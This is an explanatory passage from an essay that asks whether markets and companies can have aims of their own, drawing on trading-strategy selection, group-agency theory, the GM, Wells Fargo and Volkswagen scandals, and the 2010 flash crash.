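The table's waiting times apply to a strategy chosen before anyone saw its results. If a researcher tests many strategies and keeps the best, the same lead is much weaker evidence that the strategy works. Farmer gives the example of 20 random strategies, each tested on four years of prices, and sees a good chance that at least one will show a lead of two standard deviations. The chance is 37 per cent if the strategies are independent. It exceeds 50 per cent with 31 strategies, and about 23 of 1,000 worthless strategies will show a lead that large. The best of the 1,000 will typically have a Sharpe ratio of about 1.6 over the four years, as high as the median Swedish firm's, even though the strategy's true ratio is zero.

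This is back-test overfitting, in which the search finds rules that fit accidents in past prices that will not recur. Copying an overfitted program reproduces its rule exactly, but not the luck that made it look profitable. A researcher can require a lead of four standard deviations, because the chance that any of 1,000 worthless strategies will reach it is only about 3 per cent. But a genuine strategy with a ratio of 1 then needs 16 years of data, and few patterns in markets last that long. High-frequency traders can apply this standard much more easily, because a strategy with a ratio of 4 needs only a year of data. Researchers can also hold back some data for a final test, though this works only if they don't keep searching until something passes it.

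Investors face the same problem when they choose between fund managers. Given enough managers, some will have excellent four-year records by chance, just as some of Alchian's Parisians were still tossing coins after ten years. *Darwinian Adverse Selection* (2015) shows that luck can even allow a whole class of bad investors to survive. In its model, rational investors all hold the same diversified portfolio, so a deep enough crash ruins them all. Irrational investors each put everything into one asset picked at random. Each is more likely to be ruined than a rational investor, but some will have picked the few assets that held their value. These survivors may then appear to have predicted the crash.

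Prices can remain efficient even when lucky traders become richer than smart ones, as in a model by Massari described in *Self-Fulfilling Prophecies, Quasi Non-Ergodicity and Wealth Inequality* (2020).

### Does the market favour accurate traders?

Selection may not favour the traders who forecast best, even when lucky records mislead no one. In *If You're so Smart, why Aren't You Rich?*, Blume and Easley (2006) first studied complete markets, where people can trade a claim on every possible event. They found that a trader's long-run survival there depends only on beliefs and patience, meaning how much the trader values the future compared with the present. Among equally patient traders, selection favours those whose beliefs are closest to the truth.

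A simple game shows how patience can outweigh accuracy. Ann and Bob repeatedly bet on a fair coin. Ann correctly gives heads a 50 per cent chance, while Bob gives it 60 per cent, and each splits their money between heads and tails in those proportions. Each head multiplies Bob's wealth relative to Ann's by 0.6/0.5, or 1.2, and each tail multiplies it by 0.4/0.5, or 0.8. One head and one tail together multiply it by 0.96, so after fifty of each, his relative wealth has fallen by 87 per cent. Suppose instead that Ann spends 5 per cent of her money before each toss and Bob spends only 2 per cent. Bob's relative wealth then rises by about 2 per cent for each pair of one head and one tail, and despite his mistake about the coin, he eventually owns nearly all of their combined wealth.

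Real markets are incomplete, since many risks have no contract that covers them. Blume and Easley found that accurate traders may lose their advantage in such markets, and that survival can also depend on people's preferences.

Mistaken traders may profit from the risk they create. De Long, Shleifer and colleagues (1990), in *Noise Trader Risk in Financial Markets*, imagined two assets that pay the same guaranteed dividend. One has a fixed price, while the other's price varies with the optimism of noise traders, who wrongly believe they have special information. Well-informed investors can see when the second asset is cheap, but they buy less of it because they may have to sell when noise traders are even more pessimistic. This keeps the price low on average and raises the return for anyone who holds the asset. Moderately optimistic noise traders hold more of it than informed investors do,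 so they can earn more on average. Very optimistic ones push the price up so far that they lose this advantage.

De Long and colleagues concluded that Friedman's argument for selection was incomplete, but they warned against making too much of their result. High average returns do not guarantee survival. Suppose a bet is equally likely to multiply a player's money by 1.6 or by 0.5. The average gain is 5 per cent a round, so after twenty rounds players have on average 2.7 times what they started with. But a few very lucky players account for that high average, and a player with ten wins and ten losses has only 11 per cent of the original money left.

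The outcome also depends on how newcomers choose whom to copy. In De Long and colleagues' model, noise traders could persist and sometimes take over the market if newcomers copied whichever strategy had recently earned more. When newcomers also considered the risk behind those earnings, noise traders became less important over time. The trustees of a pension scheme therefore influence which strategies survive by deciding how to measure success, even if they don't know how any of the strategies work.

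In a later model, presented in *The Survival of Noise Traders in Financial Markets* (1991), De Long, Shleifer and colleagues found that traders who misjudge risk can, with a probability close to one, come to hold a large share of the wealth. However, the model assumes that these traders do not affect prices, which is hard to believe once they hold most of the wealth. In the model in *Persistence of Bounded Rationality in Financial Markets* (2026), whether less rational traders persist depends on how they and more rational traders affect each other, and on the frictions each type faces.

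### Profit and stability

A strategy can also be profitable and accurate while making the market less stable. In the model by Scholl and colleagues, only returns determine how a strategy's wealth changes, so making prices jump doesn't reduce that wealth unless the jumps reduce the strategy's own returns. Over one 200-year run, prices varied more when trend followers were rich and less when value investors were. Changes in the three strategies' wealth accounted for 79 per cent of the variation in volatility. The worst periods came when value investors suddenly lost money while trend followers still had plenty. But near the efficient point, value investors earned more when trend followers had more money, so removing trend followers might also have weakened value investors, who steadied prices.

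The E-mini data show a similar tension between profit and liquidity. Some high-frequency firms mostly took liquidity, by trading against other people's waiting orders, while others mostly supplied it. After adjusting for general market movements, Baron and colleagues found that the takers earned an average of 91 per cent a year and the suppliers 23 per cent. But the suppliers earned more relative to the risk they took, with an average Sharpe ratio of 5.85 against 4.29. Investors who judged the firms by returns alone would have moved their money to the takers, while those who also considered risk might have chosen the suppliers. The takers' share of all trading rose from 15 per cent to 23 per cent in two years. This need not have made the market less stable, since taking liquidity can help prices reflect news sooner, and high-frequency trading as a whole cost other traders only about 22 cents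 for every $10,000 traded.

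## Can a company or a market have aims that no person in it has?

Selection can spread a business habit or a trading rule that nobody chose, but having a habit is not the same as having an aim. The second premise of the comparison with AI is that companies and trading algorithms behave as if they had aims. When people say that a supermarket wants to expand into Poland, they usually just mean that its managers want to. Writers who warn about companies need the stronger claim that a company can pursue a goal, or settle on a course of action, that none of its people favours.

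### Boards that decide what every director opposes

The American philosopher Peter French argued in *The Corporation as a Moral Person* (1979) that companies can have intentions of their own. He based this on what he called a corporation's internal decision structure, which consists of a chart of who answers to whom and a set of rules for recognising when a decision counts as the company's. The rules might require, for example, that enough directors voted on the decision and that it fits established policy. Suppose three directors vote to buy a rival. One has taken a bribe, another wants to please the chairman, and the third owns shares in the rival. If the vote follows the rules and the company has a policy of growing by acquisition, then on French's account the company bought its rival in order to grow, although no director voted for that reason.

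John Danley, another philosopher, replied that only people can intend anything. According to Youngstown State University's notes on his reply, he also doubted that such a structure reflects how companies really make decisions. If three managers settle everything over lunch and the board only signs, the chart shows little about who decided what, or why.

French's directors all wanted the purchase, but Christian List and Philip Pettit went further in *Group Agency* (2011). They call something an agent if it has goals and views about how things are, and acts on those goals in light of those views. A group agent, as the term is used here, is an organisation that forms judgements and acts on them in a way that nobody could work out by looking at its members one by one.

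Suppose three directors must decide whether to fit a guard to a machine. They agree that they should fit it if the danger is serious, the guard works and the company can afford it.

| Director | Is the danger serious? | Does the guard work? | Is the cost bearable? | Fit the guard? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| B | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| C | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |

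If the directors vote on the guard directly, they reject it unanimously. But if they also vote on the three questions, their minutes will show that the guard meets every condition for fitting it. A board that has to follow its own findings must therefore adopt a measure that every director opposes. Pettit called this the discursive dilemma. Futility Closet's *The Discursive Dilemma* (2016) retells his version, in which three employees vote on whether to give up some pay.

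The dilemma need not be rare. If each director answered each question by tossing a coin, there would be 512 equally likely patterns of votes. Majorities accept all three points in 64 of them. In 42 of those 64, most directors still oppose the guard, including 6 in which all three oppose it. Real directors share information and influence one another, so they would probably agree more often than if they voted at random.

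A group can also refuse what most of its members favour, as in a court case in Pettit's *Groups with Minds of Their Own* (2003). Three judges must grant a retrial if the first trial used inadmissible evidence or if someone forced the defendant to confess. Judge A believes only that the evidence was inadmissible, judge B believes only that the confession was forced, and judge C believes neither. Judges A and B therefore favour a retrial, but if the court votes on each ground separately, it will reject both by two votes to one and refuse the retrial.

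List and Pettit proved in 2002 that no voting method can solve this problem if it allows each member to hold any consistent set of views, counts all members equally, and settles every question by the same rule, using only the votes on that question. When the questions are logically linked, as the directors' are, every such method sometimes produces judgements that contradict one another or leave a question open. To be consistent, a board must sometimes derive its answer to one question from its answers to others, even if most members disagree with that answer.

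In practice, such questions often come up months apart. The directors might record in January that the danger is serious, accept an engineer's report in March that the guard works, and agree in June that the company can afford it. An insurer or a court can then ask why the machine still has no guard, even though no director has wanted one at any point.

### The case for explaining everything by the members

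Kirk Ludwig, a philosopher of action, argues in *From Plural to Institutional Agency* (2017) that statements about what an institution does are really statements about people who have accepted roles in it and act accordingly. On this view, the directors resemble a couple who toss a coin to decide who washes the dishes. The one who loses doesn't want to wash them, but both agreed to the toss, and nobody would conclude that the couple has a mind of its own.

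List and Pettit accept that a board is no more than its members and the way they are organised, but they argue that treating it as an agent still helps to explain and predict what it does. In the coin-tossing example, 64 patterns of votes lead the board to buy the guard. A safety inspector who knows that the board has accepted all three points, and that it sticks to its findings, can predict the purchase without knowing which pattern occurred. The inspector can also write to the board about a contradiction in its minutes and expect a reply.

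Other critics point out that directors can foresee the outcome. Director A believes that the guard works but opposes buying it. A votes that it does not work, which creates a majority for that finding, and the board rejects the guard, as all three directors wanted. So a board departs from its members' wishes only if they vote honestly or fail to see where their findings lead. But anyone who read only the minutes would think that the board doubted the guard, when two of its three members believed in it. The board may also have to defend its false finding when it considers the same guard for another factory.

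Alexander and Morley (2021), in *Accounting for groups*, object that the conditions in List and Pettit's proof are neither a natural description of how groups judge nor a natural standard for how they should. If they are right, the proof shows what can happen to a board under certain rules, but researchers would need the records of real companies to find out whether anything similar does happen.

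### Why a market is not like a board

Markets produce results that nobody in them intended. Adam Ferguson, a Scottish philosopher, wrote in 1767 that nations stumble upon institutions that are "the result of human action, but not the execution of any human design". The economist Friedrich Hayek gave the example of tin in *The Use of Knowledge in Society* (1945). If a source of tin dries up, its price rises, and thousands of firms use less of it without knowing why it has become scarce. Together they save tin as they would if someone had planned it, although nobody did. Hayek later contrasted unplanned orders like this one with organisations, which people set up to serve a purpose.

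A market has no procedure for forming judgements, and nobody in it is responsible for keeping its prices consistent. Suppose one contract pays $1 if a party wins an election and another pays $1 if it loses. If both cost 60 cents, the prices imply that each outcome has a 60 per cent chance, which is impossible. A trader can sell one of each for $1.20, pay out $1 whatever happens and keep 20 cents, so the contradiction will soon disappear. But if each sale costs 12 cents in fees, the trader would lose 4 cents, and the contradictory prices may last. By contrast, a company's directors who find a contradiction in their minutes have a reason to resolve it even if they earn nothing from it.

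The company that runs a market can still be a group agent. The Stockholm exchange began selling faster connections because its managers decided to, but nobody decided how much faster trading would become as a result.

### Does selection give a thing aims?

In *The Intentional Stance* (1987), Daniel Dennett holds that a thing really has beliefs and desires if assuming that it does reliably predicts its behavior. This test for having aims doesn't require a board or a procedure. For example, someone playing against a chess program can predict many of its moves by assuming that it wants to win, without knowing anything about its code. Dennett accepts that describing something as simple as a thermostat in this way adds almost nothing.

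Whether a trading program passes the test depends on the aim attributed to it. If a program that buys whenever prices have risen wanted profit, it would change its method when the method stopped making money. But a program with fixed rules will keep buying and losing money until its owner switches it off. Assuming a desire for profit therefore predicts the owner's behaviour well but the program's badly. The assumption works much better for a program that adjusts its rules according to its results.

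It also works badly for a population that selection has shaped. The traffic in Alchian's example ends up on the road with petrol, as if the drivers had looked for it. But if the petrol stations move to a road that no car has taken, the traffic stops, whereas a driver who wanted petrol would turn round and search for it.

In the 1980s and 1990s, the philosophers Ruth Millikan and Karen Neander developed the view that selection gives things functions, and that a trait's function is the effect that made it survive and spread. The heart's function is to pump blood rather than to make a thumping noise, because pumping helped animals with hearts to survive. Similarly, if sweets by the till spread because the chains that put them there earned more and opened new shops on the same plan, the sweets' function is to raise sales, even if no manager ever thought about it. But a thing can have a function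 without having an aim, as a heart does. Its function explains why it is there, while an aim helps to predict what something will do when its usual method fails.

Philosophers disagree about whether a trait can have a function just because things with it survive, even if they are never copied. Hard rocks on a beach outlast soft ones, yet few people would say the hardness has a function. If copying is necessary, a habit that remains only because firms without it went bankrupt has no function either.

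A program's function can also differ from its owner's aim. If a researcher picked the program by back-testing, its function is to do well on past prices, and it can do that and still lose money in live trading.

### General Motors and the label on a faulty switch

In February 2014, General Motors (GM) began recalling Chevrolet Cobalts and other cars because their ignition switches turned too easily. A knock or a heavy key ring could shut off a moving car's engine, power steering, power brakes and airbags. GM acknowledged 15 deaths, while IndustryWeek's *GM Reaches Settlement After Criminal Ignition Probe* (2015) reports at least 124.

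GM's board hired Valukas, a former federal prosecutor, to find out why the recall had taken so long. In *Examining Accountability and Corporate Culture in Wake of the GM Recalls* (2014), he told the US Senate that a single engineer had approved a switch far below GM's own specification. The engineers who looked into complaints in 2004 and 2005 knew that the cars could stall, but did not realise that the airbags would then fail. They classed stalling as a matter of "customer convenience". Weinstein and Wild explain in *The General Motors Cobalt ignition failure case study* that this allowed the engineers to weigh the cost of a repair, which would have been irrelevant to a safety defect.

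GM rejected a better-shaped key that would have cost less than a dollar a car. Valukas's *Report to Board of Directors of General Motors Company Regarding Ignition Switch* (2014) describes a March 2005 committee presentation that listed two "Best Solutions", neither of which improved the switch itself. By then GM had written to dealers, but not to car owners, advising that drivers take unnecessary items off their key rings.

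This resembles French's account more than the discursive dilemma. The label determined which rule applied, and engineers could follow that rule honestly in meeting after meeting without asking whether the car was safe. No committee found that its own judgements committed it to something its members opposed. Danley's doubt about formal structures applies too. Atlanta Black Star's *General Motors Inquiry Cites Years of Negligence Regarding Fatal Defect* quotes Valukas, who wrote that the switch had passed through "an astonishing number of committees" but that he could not identify anyone who had actually made the decision. The Vindicator's *Valukas’ GM faulty ignition switch report released* describes what employees called the "GM nod", in which everyone at a meeting agreed to a plan that nobody intended to carry out.

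Some people at GM saw the danger. Jennings and Trautman (2016), in *Ethical Culture and Legal Liability*, quote an employee whose engine cut out at 45 miles an hour in 2005 and who warned colleagues of "a serious safety problem" that might need a big recall. They also argue that lawyers hired by companies to write reports tend to conclude that nobody intended any harm. The Center for Auto Safety, a consumer group, complained in a 2014 letter to Valukas that he had left out evidence that senior managers regarded stalling as a safety defect. GM faced lawsuits and a criminal investigation at the time, so a finding of confusion suited it better than one of intent.

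Confusion no longer explains GM's delay from 2012 onward. By that spring, GM's investigators and some supervisors and lawyers had learned that the switch could disable the airbags, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Manhattan U.S. Attorney Announces Criminal Charges Against General Motors*. The law required the company to report a safety defect within five days, but staff kept the matter out of the normal recall process, and GM told the regulator about 20 months later. GM admitted the failure in 2015 and paid $900 million, but prosecutors charged no individual employees, according to JURIST's *GM reaches $900 million settlement of criminal charges over faulty ignition switches* (2015).

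### Wells Fargo's sales targets

Staff at Wells Fargo, an American bank, opened as many as 2.1 million accounts that customers had never authorised, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Wells Fargo sales practices report*. In Wells Fargo's *Sales Practices Investigation Report* (2017), four of the bank's independent directors blamed the retail division's sales targets, which generally rose every year. Some managers rang their subordinates several times a day to check on sales, and many employees feared losing their jobs if they missed a target.

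As the targets became harder to reach, customers used fewer of their new accounts. The share of accounts that customers funded with more than a trivial sum fell from about 90 per cent in 2005 to below 80 per cent in 2012. Senior managers blamed dishonest individuals, and the bank dismissed about 5,300 people for breaking its sales rules. Yet allegations of misconduct kept rising until late 2013, because the remaining staff and the replacements faced the same pressure. That the behaviour continued after many of the people had changed is good evidence that the organisation caused it.

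From 2013, the bank raised its targets more slowly and watched sales more closely. Allegations fell, and by 2016 customers were paying money into more than 95 per cent of new accounts. The bank made both changes at about the same time, so it is unclear from the figures which mattered more. In September 2016, it announced that it would end its product sales targets.

Selection may also have worked inside the bank. If honest employees missed their targets and left, while dishonest ones met theirs and were promoted, the workforce would have become less honest without anyone planning it. Testing this would require comparing the sales methods of employees who left with those of employees who stayed.

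The directors found no sign that the bank's top managers wanted false accounts. But some regional managers explicitly told staff to sell customers things they did not need, and the head of the retail division and her risk officer kept the number of dismissals from the board. The directors thought these two probably wanted to deal with the problem in their own way. The head of the division declined an interview, so the investigators could not ask her about this. *One Take on the Report of the Independent Directors of Wells Fargo* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2017) points out that the four directors who ran the investigation had reason to show that managers had withheld information from them, because a firm that advises shareholders had recommended voting against all four.

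### Volkswagen's engineers chose to cheat

Volkswagen's staff knew from the start that they were cheating. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Volkswagen AG Agrees to Plead Guilty and Pay $4.3 Billion*, engineers began designing a diesel engine for the American market in 2006. They realised that it could not both meet new limits on nitrogen oxides and attract enough buyers, so they wrote software to cheat the official test, which follows a published driving pattern. When the software detected this pattern, it kept emissions within the limit. On the road it cut back the emission controls, and the cars emitted up to 40 times the legal limit. Volkswagen sold about 590,000 of these cars in the United States.

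Prosecutors allege in the U.S. Department of Justice's *Second Superseding Indictment* that some employees raised concerns in 2006, and that the head of engine development let the project continue after a contentious meeting in October 2007. In 2012, some cars began to break down, and engineers suspected that the software was keeping the cars in test mode for too long. They explained this to two senior managers, who allegedly encouraged them to keep hiding it. Engineers later made the software better at recognising a test by having it check the angle of the steering wheel.

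In a plea agreement reproduced by Derechos Human Rights, one engineer, James Liang, admitted planning the software with others. In May 2025, a German court convicted four former Volkswagen managers of fraud (Connor, *4 ex-VW managers guilty of fraud over diesel test scandal*, 2025). Euronews (2025) reported that the four could still appeal and that prosecutors were trying to find out how many others at the company had known.

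Particular people planned and hid this deception, so explaining it doesn't require a group mind. The company also pleaded guilty, but its agreement with the U.S. Department of Justice rests on a rule that makes it responsible for its employees' acts. A company can therefore be guilty of a crime without having any aim of its own. French could reply that the deception belonged to the company too, because selling diesels in America was one of Volkswagen's strategic goals and managers used their official powers to pursue it. That may be right, but the engineers' intentions were still their own.

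### Which of them are agents

A company is a group agent to the extent that its people form judgements by a settled procedure, act on them and correct contradictions. Many boards do this fairly well. GM's committees did not in 2005, because nobody connected what one group of engineers knew about the switch with what another knew about the airbags. Yudkowsky denies that companies have coherent goals at all, and managers and shareholders do often want different things. But a board can be consistent about one matter, such as a guard on a machine, without being consistent about everything.

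The discursive dilemma shows that a board can adopt a plan that every director opposes. In the three scandals, however, each company pursued an aim that people in it shared. GM's executives wanted lower costs, Wells Fargo's wanted more sales and Volkswagen's wanted American customers. Nobody at GM before 2012, or at the top of Wells Fargo, seems to have intended the harm that followed.

Neither a market nor a population of trading strategies is an agent in this sense, even when selection has made the strategies very good at making money. A program with fixed rules has a function and, at most, the minimal kind of aim that a thermostat has. A program that learns can have an aim in Dennett's sense, because it may find a new way to raise its score when the old one stops working. Its owner chose the score but may not know how the program will raise it.

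## Flash crashes: harm from programs that each followed instructions

Market prices can collapse when hardly anyone trading wants them to, so markets are a good test of the third premise, that what companies and trading algorithms do departs from what their creators intended. On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, American share prices fell by 5 to 6 per cent in about four and a half minutes and regained nearly all of that loss within half an hour. This was a flash crash, a very fast, deep fall in prices that largely reverses within minutes or hours. No news explained it, and most of the programs involved seem to have followed their owners' instructions.

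### 6 May 2010, minute by minute

Prices had been falling all day because of bad economic news from Europe. At 2:32 p.m. in New York, the fund company Waddell & Reed began selling 75,000 E-mini contracts, the S&P 500 futures that high-frequency firms trade profitably. The contracts were worth about $4.1 billion, and selling them would protect the company if the shares it owned fell further. It used a program set to sell 9 per cent of the previous minute's trading volume, with no limit on price or time.

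The Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which oversees futures, and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which oversees shares, investigated the crash together. They published their findings that September as part of the CFTC's *Staff Report on May 6, 2010 Market Events*. *The Flash Crash*, by Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, quotes the joint report's timeline and adds records that identify every account trading the E-mini. According to the joint report, the same company had sold 75,000 contracts once before in the previous year, using a combination of manual orders and programs that took account of price and time as well as volume. That sale took more than five hours, compared with about twenty minutes on May 6.

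At first there were enough buyers. High-frequency traders and long-term investors bought some of the contracts. Arbitrageurs, who profit from price differences between markets, bought E-minis in Chicago and sold the matching shares in New York. But high-frequency traders rarely hold anything for long, and shortly before the low point they sold about 2,000 of the contracts they had just bought. In the fourteen seconds from 2:45:13, they mostly passed the same contracts back and forth. The joint report found that they traded more than 27,000 contracts in that time, about half of the market's total, but ended up with only about 200 more than they had started with.

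By 2:45:28, there were waiting orders to buy fewer than 1,050 E-mini contracts, less than 1 per cent of the number at the start of the day. At that moment the exchange's Stop Logic software paused trading for five seconds, as it does when waiting orders would move the E-mini's price by more than 6 index points, roughly half a per cent. Traders could still place, change and cancel orders during the pause, and the exchange then restarted trading with an auction like the one it holds at the start of each day. The price steadied and began to climb, and by 3:08 it had almost returned to its level before the drop.

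The trouble lasted longer in individual shares. Many small investors had left stop-loss orders, which tell a broker to sell if a share falls to a certain price, and these orders reached a market with hardly any buyers. Some were filled at stub quotes, absurd prices that market makers enter only because they have to offer some price. Accenture, a consulting firm, fell from about $40 to one cent in three minutes and was back at $39.51 a minute later (Aldrich, Grundfest and Laughlin, *The Flash Crash*, 2016). Apple briefly traded at almost $100,000. The exchanges later cancelled more than 20,000 trades in over 300 shares and funds, all made between 2:40 and 3:00 at least 60 per cent away from the 2:40 price.

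### Selling that sped itself up

Waddell & Reed's program gauged the market by volume, the number of contracts changing hands. Volume is a poor guide to how much selling a market can absorb. If the program sells a contract to one firm, which sells it to a second, which sells it to a third, volume rises by three, even though neither of the first two firms wanted to keep the contract and the third may not either.

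Suppose that everyone else's ordinary trading comes to 20,000 contracts a minute, and that each contract the program sells changes hands k times within the minute, counting the first sale. Then

volume this minute = 20,000 + k × (program's sales this minute)

program's sales next minute = 0.09 × (volume this minute)

In the first minute the program sells 9 per cent of 20,000, or 1,800 contracts. What happens next depends on k.

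| Minute | Program's sales if k = 1 | If k = 8 | If k = 12 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,800 | 1,800 | 1,800 |
| 2 | 1,962 | 3,096 | 3,744 |
| 3 | 1,977 | 4,029 | 5,844 |
| 4 | 1,978 | 4,701 | 8,111 |
| 5 | 1,978 | 5,185 | 10,560 |

If each contract changes hands once, the program's sales level off just below 2,000 a minute. If each changes hands eight times, they eventually level off at about 6,400. If each changes hands 12 times, sales keep growing, because every contract the program sells leads it to sell another 1.08 contracts a minute later.

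The real program sold about 35,000 contracts in the thirteen minutes before the pause, an average of 2,700 a minute, so its sales did not surge as they do in the last column. But a person selling by hand would probably have slowed down when the buyers disappeared, while the program would slow down only if volume fell, and volume was rising.

### Why the buyers ran out

Kirilenko and colleagues sorted more than 15,000 accounts by how they traded. They classified sixteen as high-frequency traders, and these had done about a third of all trading in the three days before the crash. As a group, they never held more than about 4,000 contracts, either on the day of the crash or before it. Together with the slower market makers, they held no more than 6,000. Yet in the minutes before the crash, long-term sellers sold about 30,000 more contracts than long-term buyers bought. Other traders bought most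 of the difference, probably including arbitrageurs who sold shares at the same time and so spread the price fall from Chicago's futures market to New York's stock market.

Kirilenko and colleagues compared high-frequency traders' holdings with the price second by second to see whether these traders had changed their behaviour during the crash. They normally bought just before the price rose and sold just before it fell. They did the same during the crash, whereas the slower market makers' pattern changed. The researchers conclude in an LSE blog post that high-frequency traders are "not simply the electronic version of traditional market makers", who buy when others are selling.

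The fast traders may still have made the crash worse. A trader who habitually sells as the price starts to fall can deepen a crash without changing that habit, and the price dropped considerably further while these firms were selling their 2,000 contracts. Kirilenko and colleagues also do not independently confirm the joint report. All of them had worked for the CFTC as staff or contractors, and the report drew on an early version of their paper.

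CME Group, which owns the Chicago exchange, insisted that its markets had "functioned properly". The blog Misunderstood Finance (2010) quotes its argument that the 75,000 contracts made up only 1.3 per cent of the day's volume, and less than 9 per cent of the volume while the program was running. CME had an interest in defending its exchange, and its argument relies on volume, as the program did. By the time of the pause, the program had sold more than thirty times as many contracts as the remaining buyers were offering to buy. CME's case is better supported by what happened after the pause. The program sold its other 40,000 contracts then, mostly while the price was rising, so selling on this scale did not have to cause a crash if buyers were present.

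Menkveld and Yueshen, in an article also called *The Flash Crash*, blame the way American trading is split among many exchanges. SPY, a fund that holds the shares in the S&P 500, should cost almost exactly what the E-mini implies, because arbitrageurs buy whichever is cheaper and sell the other. Yueshen explains in INSEAD Knowledge's *Warning Tremors Before a Flash Crash* that this link failed. At the worst point, sellers were offering E-minis for over 1 per cent less than buyers were bidding for SPY. Waddell & Reed was selling only E-minis, which Menkveld and Yueshen estimate cost it between $98.6 million and $229.8 million.

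Menkveld and Yueshen describe their evidence as "suggestive". According to Aldrich and colleagues, the two date the breakdown to about 2:44:27, but the E-mini's steep fall had started two or three minutes earlier. The breakdown could therefore have deepened the fall and made the recovery more uneven without starting either. Aldrich and colleagues suspect that arbitrageurs had reached their position limits. They had been buying E-minis and selling shares for several minutes, and the firms that guarantee their trades limit the size of such positions.

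Another explanation is that market makers had good reason to leave. They lose money when they trade with people who know more than they do, and economists call orders from such people toxic. Easley, López de Prado and O'Hara (2010), in *The Microstructure of the ‘Flash Crash’*, tried to measure toxicity by comparing buying with selling in batches of trades of equal volume. If sellers start 800 of 1,000 trades and buyers start 200, the imbalance is 60 per cent. The average imbalance over recent batches is called VPIN, and Easley and his colleagues found that it was rising in the hours and days before the crash.

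Andersen and Bondarenko, in *VPIN and the Flash Crash*, replied that VPIN predicted volatility poorly and reached its record high only after the crash. VPIN's inventors (Easley, López de Prado and O'Hara, 2014) answered that they did not recommend the method their critics had tested. If the critics are right about the timing, the record reading was a result of the crash and could not have served as a warning. A more modest version of the toxicity argument could still be true, since market makers may well have left because they were losing money, whether or not VPIN could detect it.

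These explanations can be combined. Bart Chilton, a CFTC commissioner, said in *Crash Cart* (Chilton, 2010) that "there was no one culprit". A large, careless sale in a nervous market, traders who would hold only small positions, and a broken link between exchanges could each have done limited damage alone.

### The five-second pause

Aldrich and colleagues also question whether the pause ended the crash. Share prices in New York normally respond to the E-mini within milliseconds, but this response disappeared for about eight minutes after the pause. They also found that reports of some SPY trades were arriving late, so traders were seeing old prices. When the delay reached 90 seconds, the system began to label these reports as late, and prices immediately started to recover. Perhaps buyers returned because they could again tell which prices were current. Aldrich and colleagues call this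 finding preliminary and accept that the pause may have been necessary for the recovery, even if it was not enough.

The five-second pause likely helped because buyers could place orders while nobody could sell to them at a still lower price. It can't have worked by reducing the volume that the selling program responded to. Five seconds is a twelfth of a minute, so losing that much trading would have cut the program's next target by only about a twelfth.

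### The case against Navinder Sarao

In April 2015, British police arrested Navinder Sarao, who traded from his bedroom at his parents' house in London. The CFTC (2015) accused him of spoofing, which means placing orders that one intends to cancel, to mislead other traders. His program placed four to six very large orders to sell E-minis, at least three or four price levels above the best offer. The program moved the orders with the market, so other traders could see them but almost never bought from them. The apparent glut of sellers was meant to push the price down, and Sarao traded to profit from the movement.

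Sarao admitted using the program for more than four hours on the day of the crash, according to the CFTC's *Federal Court in Chicago Orders U.K. Resident Navinder Singh Sarao to Pay* (2016). The program changed its orders over 81,000 times, and they made up 20 to 29 per cent of all sell orders. He agreed that he had contributed to an extreme imbalance between sellers and buyers, and a court ordered him to pay more than $38 million. In 2020 a judge sentenced him to a year of home detention. Prosecutors had asked for no more prison time because he had helped them catch others, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Trader blamed for 2010 ‘flash crash’ gets no jail for spoofing* (2020).

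Aldrich and colleagues consider it highly unlikely that Sarao caused the crash. Using data from 34 trading days, they estimated that the price fell by at most 0.0135 basis points (hundredths of a per cent) in the five seconds after someone added 2,400 sell orders at the levels he used. The E-mini lost about 500 basis points in the crash, some 37,000 times as much. They concede that other programs may have detected such orders and left the market in response, which nobody can now rule out.

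Two facts from the CFTC's own case also suggest that Sarao did not play a large role. He used the program on more than 400 trading days, but only one ended in a crash like this. He also cancelled the program's orders at 2:40, a minute or two before the steepest part of the fall. His spoofing probably helped make the market fragile, but his admission that he contributed does not show that prices would have held up without him. He meant to mislead other traders, though he had no reason to expect a crash.

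### Knight Capital's faulty server

The disaster at Knight Capital, a large American trading firm, had a much simpler cause. Knight used software to split each customer's order into smaller ones and send them to exchanges. Feldman's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* reports that a technician updating this software failed to copy the new code to one of the servers, and nobody checked. The old code on that server should have stopped sending small orders once they had filled the customer's order, but Knight had earlier moved the function that made it stop and had never tested whether it still worked.

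On 1 August 2012, a Knight Capital server kept buying and selling shares. The SEC found that 212 small customer orders led to more than 4 million trades in 154 companies' shares within 45 minutes. The Los Angeles Times' *Knight Capital’s massive trading error results in $12-million SEC fine* (2013) reports that Knight lost over $460 million and came close to bankruptcy. Knight could have prevented this, because before the market opened, one of its systems had sent staff 97 emails that mentioned an error in the software, according to Advisor.ca. Knight had not designed the emails as alerts and did not act on them.

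Knight's server also followed its instructions, but they were not the ones Knight intended, and one more careful check at the firm would have prevented the loss. On 6 May 2010, the fast traders' programs were working as their owners intended. The danger came from how the programs behaved together, so a similar check at any one firm would not have revealed it.

### Crashes that last less than a second

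Some price jumps are over before anyone could notice them. *Financial black swans driven by ultrafast machine ecology* (Johnson, Zhao and colleagues, 2012) identified 18,520 such jumps in American shares between 2006 and 2011. In each one, a price moved at least ten times in the same direction, and by more than 0.8 per cent in total, within a second and a half. For comparison, a chess grandmaster needs about 650 milliseconds to realise that the king is in checkmate. The researchers found that the sizes of the shortest events followed a different statistical pattern from those lasting more than a second, and concluded that markets enter an "all-machine phase" at these shortest timescales.

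In Johnson and colleagues' model, traders watch the last m price movements and use whichever of their strategies has recently worked best. The number of possible strategies is 2^(m+1). If m is 9, there are 1,024 strategies, and 200 traders will mostly use different ones. If m is 3, there are only 16, so each strategy has an average of 12.5 users, who buy or sell together and make the price jump. Programs that must react within milliseconds have to be simple and use little information, which corresponds to a small m. Johnson and colleagues therefore expect the fastest traders to crowd into the same few strategies without intending to.

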